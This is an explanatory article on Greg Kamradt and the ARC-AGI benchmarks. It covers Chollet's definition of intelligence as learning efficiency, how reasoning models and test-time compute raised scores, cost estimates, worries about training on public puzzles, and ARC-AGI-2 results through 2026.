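# Greg Kamradt on reasoning models, test-time compute and the pace of AI progress

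## Greg Kamradt's role and what the ARC-AGI tests measure

Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of how well artificial intelligence handles unfamiliar problems. The tests are called ARC-AGI, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They became widely known in December 2024, when OpenAI used them to present o3, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. Kamradt has since written and spoken about what this extra computing achieves, where it falls short, and how close it brings AI to general intelligence.

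ARC-AGI has had three versions. ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of small grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer and more complex reasoning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to discover.

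Kamradt's background is in business software and teaching. According to *Greg Kamradt*, AI Engineer's conference speaker profile, he worked in finance at NetApp and in strategy and predictive analytics at Salesforce, then led operations and product at the accounting company Digits. Through his own company, Leverage, he taught developers to build applications on language models. His first well-known test was *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester hides one fact in a long text, asks the model about it, and repeats this at other depths and lengths to measure how much of its advertised reading capacity the model can use. Gola (2024), in *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, counted it among the most cited tests of its kind but objected that many real applications require several facts at once and some reasoning about them. In early 2024 Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, recruited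 Kamradt to help run ARC Prize, a $1 million competition for an open-source solution to ARC-AGI-1. Kamradt led it with Bryan Landers and joined OpenAI's livestream announcing o3 that December. In January 2025, as ARC Prize (2025) announced, he became the foundation's president and joined Chollet and Knoop on its board.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Kamradt works from Chollet's definition of intelligence, which underlies the tests. The notes to Kamradt's interview on the podcast Vanishing Gradients give it as "the efficiency at which you learn new things". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it more exactly as a system's efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knew about the tasks beforehand, and experience is the relevant information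 it then took in. The difficulty of generalising depends on how much the new situations differ from anything it has practised.

Chollet wrote that skill "is merely the output of the process of intelligence". Suppose two systems tie on a game's leaderboard, but one had winning strategies built in and played a million rounds, while the other started with only the rules and played fifty. By Chollet's measure, the second is far more intelligent because it needed much less built-in knowledge and practice to reach the same skill.

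The distinction matters because developers can use enough training data or hand-built knowledge to raise a system's score without making it any better at learning, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues. For the same reason, the foundation rejects a popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It considers such automation a useful goal but not a measure of intelligence. Someone whose main concern is jobs could reasonably prefer the economic definition, since an employer has little reason to care how much training went into a system that does the work. A system that is very useful but needs fresh training for each new kind of task could count as AGI under the economic definition but not under the foundation's.

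Tests of expert knowledge have the same problem. In ARC Prize's (2025) launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2, Kamradt wrote that other benchmarks test "PhD++" skills, meaning superhuman ability or specialised learning. A model that has absorbed much of the scientific literature starts such an exam with a large advantage, so a good mark does not show how much it reasoned and how much it recalled. ARC-AGI uses tasks that are fairly easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only "core knowledge" that people have at birth or pick up very early, such as the fact that objects persist and can be counted, and that shapes can touch or be symmetrical. If people can solve such a puzzle and a far better-read model cannot, a lack of learning probably does not explain the model's failure. Kamradt also made the promotional claim that ARC-AGI is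 the only benchmark with this design, but his argument does not depend on it.

A high ARC-AGI score is harder to interpret than a low one. The score measures skill at one family of puzzles, and nobody can add up a language model's priors and experience as Chollet's definition requires. The test gets around this by making every puzzle new. A high score is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that the solver has not practised on similar puzzles, and practice material is public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI told the foundation it had trained the December 2024 version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. The rules allow this, since the training set exists to teach the format and the core knowledge, but it makes o3's score harder to interpret.

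### One puzzle, two attempts

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a puzzle made of two-by-two grids, where 0 marks an empty cell and other digits represent colours. In the first example, the input has colour 1 at the top left and nothing elsewhere, and the output has colour 1 in all four cells. The second and third inputs have colours 4 and 6 at the bottom left, and their outputs are all 4s and all 6s. The test grid has colour 8 at the bottom right and no output.

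The solver must infer the rule from three example pairs. The rule is that the colour of the one coloured cell fills the whole grid, so the right answer is four 8s. Memorising the pairs would not be enough, because none of them uses colour 8 or starts with a coloured cell at the bottom right.

Real puzzles use grids of up to thirty cells a side and up to ten colours, and their rules are harder to find. One ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, reproduced in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), contains coloured rectangles with holes and other shapes with holes. The rectangles serve as a key, and each of the other shapes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver has to count the holes, match the counts, and realise that the rectangles stand for something other than themselves.

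People and machines both get two attempts at each test grid. In his announcement, Kamradt explains that some puzzles are ambiguous and need a second guess, and that the extra attempt also gives some protection against mistakes in the puzzles themselves. The solver chooses the height and width of the answer as well as its colours. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, a solver gets credit for a puzzle only if every cell is correct in all of its test grids. People see coloured squares on a screen, while a language model receives the same grids as rows of digits. In the foundation's own tests on the first two generations, the model cannot search the web or run code.

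### Hidden puzzles and the price of an answer

The foundation withholds some puzzles because anything on the public internet may end up in a model's training data. The counts below come from Kamradt's announcement and, for the first generation, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Practice, open to anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Self-testing, open to anyone |
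| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Final ranking in the Kaggle competition |

To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send its puzzles to the company's servers. Its testing policy requires providers to agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time, which is why it calls this set "semi-private". The private evaluation set is safer because it stays on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, where entries run without an internet connection. Models available only through a company's servers therefore cannot be tested on the private set, so their published scores come from the semi-private one.

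Hidden puzzles become less reliable as a test when they are reused. Organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in all four ARC-AGI-1 competitions, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that they gave out about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about what worked. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation sorted puzzles so that average human accuracy on the three evaluation sets differs by no more than one percentage point. A model that does much better on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones has therefore probably trained on the public ones. Knoop conceded in ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's results that this comparison can miss heavy training on the public puzzles when the hidden ones closely resemble them, because the model can improve on both sets.

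Another weakness of accuracy is that spending more money can raise it. A program that tried rule after rule would eventually solve the puzzles, but Kamradt wrote in his announcement that such a search would not be intelligence. In the December 2024 post on o3, Chollet had already made reporting efficiency a requirement. Starting with the launch of ARC-AGI-2, the foundation committed to reporting a cost with every result, and it caps each test run at $10,000. It reported a cost of $17 per task for human solvers, including the fee for showing up. Kamradt thought the true limit was closer to $2 to $5.

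Cost in dollars is a rough measure, though. The foundation works from retail prices, so its estimate can change even when the computation doesn't. In March 2025 it listed the cheaper of the two December 2024 runs of o3 at $200 a task, and in December 2025 it applied a different price and listed the same run at $26. Price also doesn't measure efficiency as Chollet defines it, which is about how much a system must take in to learn. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring this by counting the actions a player needs.

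### Answering at once and reasoning first

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A pure LLM, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists as a "base LLM", goes straight to its answer. A reasoning model has had further training to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024 were early examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes them as having extra time to produce and refine reasoning before the final answer.

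On the two-by-two puzzle, a pure LLM would output four digits immediately. A reasoning model might first write that the colour spreads down and to the right, which fits the first example. It could then check the second example, where the colour starts at the bottom and also fills the cell above. That could lead it to a simpler rule, that the colour fills everything.

This working takes computation each time someone poses a problem, called test-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model. A developer can increase test-time compute by letting one chain of thought run longer, or by having the model write many chains and taking a vote among their answers. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes both methods and reports that accuracy rises and efficiency falls as developers combine them.

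Kamradt's launch announcement classed GPT-4.5 as a pure LLM, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini as using a single chain of thought, and o1-pro and the preview version of o3 as adding "search/synthesis". That last label involves some guesswork, because OpenAI did not disclose how those systems worked. Chollet thought o3 searched among possible chains of thought, but said its exact workings were a matter for speculation.

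### Who wrote what

Kamradt, Chollet and Knoop all write for the foundation's website, often in similar terms, so any account of Kamradt's views must establish who wrote each text. Kamradt wrote the announcement of ARC-AGI-2, and Willison (2025), quoting it the next day, credits him by name. Chollet wrote the December 2024 report on o3, including its theory of how the model works, as Willison (2024) confirms. Knoop wrote the December 2025 review of results, in which he thanks Kamradt for his work as president.

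The authorship of two posts from 2025 is less certain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from April, is probably Kamradt's. It thanks Knoop for reviewing a draft and Henry Pinkard for leading the data analysis, and the reference list of the ARC-AGI-2 paper puts Kamradt's name next to the post's web address. But the same list swaps two titles, so Kamradt seems to have written the December 2024 report and Chollet the April analysis. The June post on the lack of a clear winner reads more like Knoop's work, because its author writes in the first person and cites usage trends at Zapier, Knoop's company. It is safest to attribute its arguments to the foundation. Kamradt is also a likely but unconfirmed author of ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, because it thanks both Chollet and Knoop for early review. It analyses a model that nearly completed the third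 test under one of two set-ups.

Kamradt co-wrote the ARC-AGI-2 paper with Chollet, Knoop, Landers and Pinkard. He is also a co-author of the reports on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, the second of which is *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Because these technical papers are joint work, they are good evidence of positions Kamradt was willing to put his name to, but weaker evidence of which arguments he originated.

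## What reasoning models gained from computing longer on each problem

In his March 2025 announcement for ARC Prize, Kamradt wrote that ARC-AGI-1 had pinpointed the moment in late 2024 "when AI moved beyond pure memorization". He meant OpenAI's results with o3. He said the preview version of that model had gone from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem without having practised them. He added that such systems were highly inefficient and still needed a lot of human supervision in training before they could handle a new domain. His claim is therefore fairly modest, that the model had a small amount of an ability pure LLMs had lacked, and that it was expensive to use.

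Before reasoning models, pure LLMs had made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues point out that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up pure LLMs more than 10,000-fold in between.

### The scores, up and then down

OpenAI's first reasoning models improved on this, but not by much. In September 2024 ARC Prize measured o1-preview at 18% and the smaller o1-mini at 9.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a pure LLM, got 14%. On the public evaluation set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview both scored 21%, but Claude took about 20 seconds per puzzle while o1-preview took more than four minutes. The full o1 reached 32% at its highest setting, according to a chart from OpenAI's December livestream transcribed in *Live blog* (Willison, 2024).

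Kamradt told the MLOps Community in an interview that one of OpenAI's board members emailed early that December to ask for a test of a new model. OpenAI claimed 87% on the public puzzles and wanted to know whether the model would do as well on hidden ones. Kamradt ran part of the test from a conference in Vancouver. The result held up on the semi-private set, where the model, now called o3-preview, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute.

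The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse, scoring 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. In June, ARC Prize's comparison of reasoning systems included a usable score for the high setting, 60.8%.

| Model | Tested | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (semi-private set) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| o1 (low, medium, high) | December 2024 | 25%, 31%, 32% |
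| o3-preview (smaller, larger budget) | December 2024 | 75.7%, 87.5% |
| o3 (low, medium, high) | April to June 2025 | 41%, 53%, 60.8% |
| o4-mini (low, medium, high) | April to June 2025 | 21%, 42%, 58.7% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview had one attempt at each puzzle and the o3 models had two, so the table slightly overstates the improvement. Differences of a few points also mean little with only 100 puzzles. The livestream chart showed o1-preview at 13%, five points below the September figure.

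The drop in score from o3-preview to o3 has several possible causes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that it ran with less test-time compute. It also said it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of these changes.

### Ways to spend computation on a puzzle

The simplest method is one long chain of thought. Kamradt traces it to the discovery that a model does better when told to think out loud before answering. Developers then made models continue for longer, for instance by prompting them to reflect on what they had written. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a later line can correct an earlier one. *ARC Prize 2025* reproduces working in which QwQ 32B considers whether each input row appears three times in the output, then breaks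 off with "Wait" to look at the third row. This part of the process is well established because companies charge for the tokens and some show the working.

A system can also choose among possible steps instead of writing straight through. In Kamradt's description, the model writes a first step and proposes ten candidates for the second. The system keeps the best candidate and repeats this until it has an answer. In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet guessed that o3 ran a search of roughly this kind, with another model grading the chains and the option to backtrack. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed. He thought o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model", meaning a single model writing out its chain with no separate search. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who helped build a related test called ConceptARC, quoted both men and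 was not sure who was right (Mitchell, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, 2024). The labs do not say which of these techniques they use.

Sampling many chains and taking a vote is easier to document. Suppose the model writes six separate chains for the two-by-two puzzle described earlier, whose test grid has colour 8 at the bottom right. Four conclude that the colour fills the grid and answer with four 8s, while two conclude that it only spreads down and to the right, which would leave the grid unchanged. The answer with four 8s wins the vote. Voting removes scattered errors, but not a mistake that most of the chains share. ARC Prize ran o3-preview with 6 samples per puzzle and then with 1,024, at OpenAI's direction. Mitchell understood that the most common answer became the final one, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

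Test-time training goes further and changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The solver takes the puzzle's few example pairs and makes many variants of them, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It trains briefly on those variants, then uses the adjusted model to predict the answer to the test grid. Each puzzle gets its own adjusted model. This method drove most of the progress in the 2024 competition, where the best score on the private evaluation set rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, had pioneered test-time training on ARC in 2023 but kept its code secret and so could not win a prize. The ARChitects won with 53.5% and published their code. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report that Kamradt co-wrote, found that no system predicting the grid directly had scored above 11% without adapting in some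 such way. Better methods mattered more than bigger budgets. The competition entries ran on about $10 of computing each, and the best score on a separate leaderboard that allowed roughly 1,000 times as much was 53.6%.

*ARC Prize 2025* calls many of these techniques "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against some feedback, improves it and repeats. For his 2024 entry, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had the model debug the most promising failures. The check is dependable because running a program shows whether it reproduces the examples. GPT-4o scored 5% by itself and 43% inside this loop. Jeremy Berman's later system evolves instructions in plain language instead of code. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, revises its draft answer up to 16 times and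 scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, software from the company Poetiq that runs Gemini 3 Pro in a loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

It can be hard for customers to tell a model from the loop around it. On Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*, Kamradt asked whether ten parallel chains count as a "scaffold" if the company runs them and merges the results on its own servers. Customers would see only one model giving one answer.

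### What 172 times the compute bought

According to the token counts in Chollet's report, o3-preview used its extra compute to write more chains of about the same length. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles with six samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per chain. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which is also about 56,000 per chain. The extra 11.8 points came from having about 170 times as many answers to choose from.

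A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added around 1.6 points. At that rate, the remaining 12.5 points would take nearly eight more doublings, or some 230 times the compute of a run that already took all night. Kamradt made the same point in dollars, saying that if a million buys a couple of points, the next couple might cost ten million and the ones after that a hundred million. He called it an "undisputable fact" that spending more at this stage improves performance, but he thought it an open question whether performance levels off below 100%.

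Two measurements are too few to settle that, but ARC Prize's later *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* suggests that gains typically level off as models get more time to reason. The o1 scores fit this pattern, rising six points from the low to the medium setting and only one from medium to high.

### The answers that never came back

In the April 2025 analysis, which is probably Kamradt's, o3 at the high setting answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles before the requests failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right.

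That makes about 30 correct answers. ARC Prize normally marks missing answers as wrong, as it did for the seven puzzles that o3 failed to return at medium. By that rule o3-high would have scored about 30%, eleven points below the low setting, mostly because of failed requests. Ranking it at 82% would have been just as misleading, because the 37 puzzles were not a random sample. The answers that came back first were the most accurate, and the puzzles that never came back tended to be ones that models with less compute also failed. ARC Prize therefore published the figures but left them off the leaderboard, and predicted that fuller testing would bring the 82% down.

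If o3-high solved the same 30 puzzles in June, its score of 60.8% implies that it solved only about half of the other 63. This is a rough check, since nobody has published the two runs side by side, but it supports the decision not to rank the model in April.

The analysis also found that wrong answers tended to take longer and use more tokens than right ones. Hard puzzles probably produce both the long chains of reasoning and the wrong answers, so this doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors. The post suggests that a model's behaviour might indicate how hard a puzzle is.

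Comparing results on the same puzzles avoids this problem. When o3-medium and o3-high both solved a puzzle, o3-high consistently used more tokens. *ARC Prize 2025* reports an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same one. So for easy puzzles, a higher setting often meant paying more for the same answer. With OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, however, more reasoning cost less.

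### Pricing a model that nobody could buy

The foundation's cost estimates for o3-preview kept changing because OpenAI did not sell the model and the foundation had to use substitute prices. In December 2024 it used a price that OpenAI recommended, as Kamradt recalled on Cognitive Revolution. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which Knoop considered a closer match given how much test-time compute o3 had used (Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, 2025). In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro. The token prices below for the first two dates are the costs divided by the token counts.

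| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Smaller run, per puzzle | Larger run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The $3,400 figure comes from Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In the ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues give $20,000 for the larger run, which matches none of the three prices. Chollet's report also mixes old and new figures. Willison recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public puzzles, but the report now lists $66,772, a figure left over from March.

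The choice of price for o3-preview affects one of Kamradt's favourite statistics. In December 2025 he said that GPT-5.2 had reached 90% on ARC-AGI-1 about 390 times more cheaply than o3-preview a year earlier. If o3-preview cost $4,560 a puzzle, GPT-5.2 cost roughly $12. The multiple would be about 2,500 using the March estimate and a little under 300 using the original one. Nobody ever paid the o3-preview price, so the exact multiple depends on the estimate used, but costs fell enormously on any of these figures.

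### Whether o3 went beyond memorisation

The day after the announcement, Mitchell asked whether o3-preview would have done as well without its training on public ARC puzzles. Chollet acknowledged that ARC Prize had not tested such a version. The released o3 later provided partial evidence. Without direct training on the puzzles, and with less compute, it still scored 53% and then 60.8%, far above o1. The training data for both o3 and pure LLMs probably included some of the puzzles, since they are public, yet GPT-4.5, a pure LLM, scored only 10.3% in March 2025. Exposure to the puzzles might explain part of the gap between o3 and o3-preview. It does not explain the jump from pure LLMs to o3 well, unless OpenAI trained o3 to reason on puzzles that closely resemble ARC's, which its statement to the foundation does not rule out.

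Later models made this objection harder to dismiss. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's working used ARC's colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Kamradt and his co-authors took this as evidence of the problem Knoop had conceded, that heavy training on the public puzzles also raises scores on the hidden ones, though they could not measure the effect. They still credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", but only in domains the model already knows well, which qualifies Kamradt's March claim.

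The foundation had made a similar distinction before o3 existed. In a September 2024 post, it described o1 as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and predicted that such models would struggle with problems that needed a new line of reasoning. Whether o3 can produce new reasoning depends largely on what counts as new. For Chollet, a system adapts when it recombines pieces it already knows into a program for an unfamiliar task, and he thought o3 did this where pure LLMs could not. No score on ARC-AGI-1 would satisfy someone who requires the pieces themselves to be new.

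Kamradt's argument also risks being circular. In his announcement, he claims that any system able to beat ARC-AGI-1 has some fluid intelligence, then treats o3's score as the sign that fluid intelligence had arrived. If the only reason to trust the test is that memorising systems fail it, the argument assumes its conclusion. But the test has independent support. The scored puzzles are hidden, each follows its own rule, and years of scaling barely raised the scores of pure LLMs. This is good evidence that recall alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that passing takes intelligence, because a system could also pass by search. The 2020 competition entries relied mainly on brute-force search, and between them they solved 49% of the private evaluation set. A score of 41% or 53% is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence than it looks, while 75.7% is much harder to explain away. Mitchell proposed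 a better check, varying the puzzles a model has solved or posing the same concept in another setting. She cited a neural network that excelled at the video game Breakout until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

Mitchell at first called o3-preview's 1,024 samples "brute-force compute" too, then withdrew the term. A trained model generates each chain, so the process is closer to heuristic search, which uses learned judgement to choose where to look. The sample counts support her correction. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. o3-preview passed that mark with 1,024 chains and reached 75.7% with six. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the model can try out many rules in one chain of 56,000 tokens, but the difference is still very large.

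Chollet rejected the charge of brute force, saying "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". This is too strong as a general claim, since Greenblatt did something similar with GPT-4o and gained 38 points, though he needed a Python interpreter to do the checking. His accuracy also rose with the logarithm of the compute, but ARC Prize observed that brute-force searches produce similar curves, so a rising curve is not evidence of intelligence. Kamradt answers the same charge by pointing to the efficiency requirement. o3-preview did badly by that standard, because it cost more than the roughly $5 a puzzle that Chollet estimated for paying a person.

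Kamradt's date for the change is harder to defend than his claim that a change happened. Before anyone outside OpenAI had tested o3, MindsAI's test-time training had reached 33% in 2023 and 55.5% by November 2024, and Greenblatt's loop had taken a pure LLM to 43%. Those systems also adapted to each puzzle, and Kamradt credits the 2024 competition with inspiring such work in his announcement. In December 2024, a general-purpose model from a large lab scored well above the specialised programs for the first time. Its released successor scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both the low and medium settings.

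## The gap between people and AI on ARC-AGI-2

When Kamradt launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, he used the gap between people and machines to argue that AI needed new ideas. People find the puzzles fairly easy, but AI systems fail them. He thought the systems lacked people's ability to learn new skills very efficiently, and that scaling up models would not make the missing abilities "spontaneously emerge". In the announcement for ARC Prize, he concluded that AI was in an "idea-constrained environment" and that the next breakthrough might come from an outsider rather than a major lab.

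The conclusion suited the post, which also invited outsiders to compete for $1 million. But it also matched the results at the time, when the best AI systems scored about 4%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, so at least part of the argument needs revising.

### What the puzzles demand

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, before the foundation existed, and the designers later added puzzles aimed at weaknesses they had seen in reasoning models. Kamradt described three of these weaknesses. First, the models struggled to interpret symbols, as in the puzzle described earlier where rectangles with holes serve as a colour key. They tried mirroring the grid or checking it for symmetry, but missed that the shapes stood for something else. Second, they could reliably find and apply a single rule, but struggled to combine several rules that affect one another. Third, they struggled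 to apply a rule differently depending on context.

Chollet and colleagues give an example of the third kind. The solver has to pick out the shapes in a grid and stack them on the left or right, depending on a cue such as the colour of each shape's outline. The researchers thought that current systems might manage the stacking but would have much more trouble choosing the side.

Some of the gap comes from how the foundation chose its puzzles. It designed new ones around the models' known weaknesses and removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 competition had solved. This is a sensible way to look for missing abilities, but a very low score then reflects how models do where they are weakest and doesn't measure how far they trail people in general.

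A low score doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Many of these puzzles need several steps to go right, and a partly correct grid gets no credit. Suppose a puzzle combines four rules and a model gets each one right 53% of the time, which was o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. It would solve about 8% of such puzzles. At 95% per rule, it would solve 81%. Steady improvement in an ability the model already had could therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new one. The calculation is crude because a model's errors on different rules are probably related, and it doesn't explain why models failed to recognise symbols at all. But Kamradt's argument doesn't rule out this explanation of the low scores.

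### How easy the puzzles are for people

The foundation tested 407 people in person between November 2024 and May 2025. In his conference talk, written up as AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before* (2025), Kamradt said his team went to San Diego and rented computers to keep the puzzles private. After a short tutorial, up to 34 people at a time worked individually in a conference room for 90 minutes. Each person received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for every correct answer. The foundation based its figure of $17 per puzzle on these payments.

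The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, with an attempt defined as viewing a grid for more than five seconds. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well participants did, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no specialist knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks may not be easy for people. The average person scored 60% in the figures Kamradt published at launch. A later paper reports that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

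Kamradt's launch table also gives a human score of 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, not that any one person scored 100%. The foundation dropped puzzles that failed this rule, so the 100% partly reflects selection. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final set, and a hard puzzle can pass if enough people try it. If only 30% of people could solve a puzzle and eight tried it, the chance that at least two would succeed is about three in four.

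The first screening was even looser, since a puzzle stayed in if two people each solved at least one of its test grids, and about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one. According to the paper, though, two independent testers later completed every puzzle in the three evaluation sets.

Selection doesn't seem to have changed the average much, though. People solved 62% of all the grids they attempted, including those the foundation later dropped, compared with the 66% reported for the final version. The study shows that untrained members of the public can solve every scored puzzle, usually in a few minutes, so models don't fail because the puzzles are impossible. Kamradt's first premise holds if "easy" means "solvable without training".

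The 60% average is a fairer comparison for a single AI system than the 100% figure, which combines many people's successes. The choice hardly mattered in March 2025, because AI systems scored far below both.

### From 0% to 95.8%

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, GPT-4.5, a pure LLM, scored 0%. The foundation estimated from partial results that o3-preview would score about 4% on its smaller budget, at $200 a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful. In their table from May 2025, a search program that won the 2020 competition scored 1.6%, ahead of o1-pro at 0.9%. The reasoning models' small lead over pure LLMs was therefore not evidence that they had begun to acquire the missing abilities.

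The scores below are the foundation's, except for the 29.4% that Berman reported in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* for a system that evolves plain-English instructions. The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| March 2025 | o3-preview, smaller budget | about 4% (estimate) |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
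| June 2025 | Best reasoning model | 8.6% |
| Later in 2025 | Berman's system | 29.4% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement system on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

By these figures, AI passed the average person between December 2025 and June 2026. GPT-6.2's score is equivalent to solving 115 of the 120 semi-private puzzles.

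Many recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-2. In October 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both scored 94.5% on the first test, but 60.4% and 72.9% respectively on the second. The harder puzzles measured something the easier ones missed, though the best models can now do both.

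### Practice on similar puzzles

One explanation for the rise is that models had been trained on similar puzzles. The main evidence from 2025 is Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's colour code, described earlier. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Kamradt and his co-authors wrote that such exposure was affecting both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they could not tell whether it was deliberate.

The colour code shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen any of the hidden puzzles or knew their rules. Knowing the format and the common concepts could still help a good deal, because the puzzles overlap more than Kamradt suggested. He said in his talk that the foundation would never ask a solver to use the same skill on two tasks. The paper describes a weaker standard, under which reviewers treated two puzzles as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both. Puzzles that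 need different programs can still share most of their concepts. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* lists it as an advantage of ARC that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set.

A model that has practised those concepts thousands of times only has to work out how a new puzzle combines them. The foundation matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty, which probably made practice on the public puzzles more useful for the hidden ones.

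Systems with very little exposure give a rough idea of how much exposure matters. CompressARC, which trains a tiny network on only one puzzle, scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the ARC puzzles themselves and got 7%. Leaving aside language models and methods that rely on masses of artificial puzzles, Vakde considers the test still unsolved for anyone interested in learning from little data. But these systems are also far smaller than commercial models, so their low scores don't isolate the effect of exposure.

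Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The public puzzles have been available to every developer since March 2025, yet scores in late 2026 run from 1.9% to 95.8%. Some developers may have trained on them much more heavily than others, but scores also vary widely among models from the same company. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 within about two weeks, and they scored 61.3%, 83.9% and 93.3%, from smallest to largest. The three probably had similar training data, in which case something other than exposure explains the differences in their scores.

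### Scale and the need for new ideas

The differences between the Claude models are some evidence against Kamradt's claim that scaling up does not supply the missing abilities. They suggest that larger reasoning models do better than smaller ones on the puzzles he had in mind. The evidence is limited because Anthropic may also train its larger models differently.

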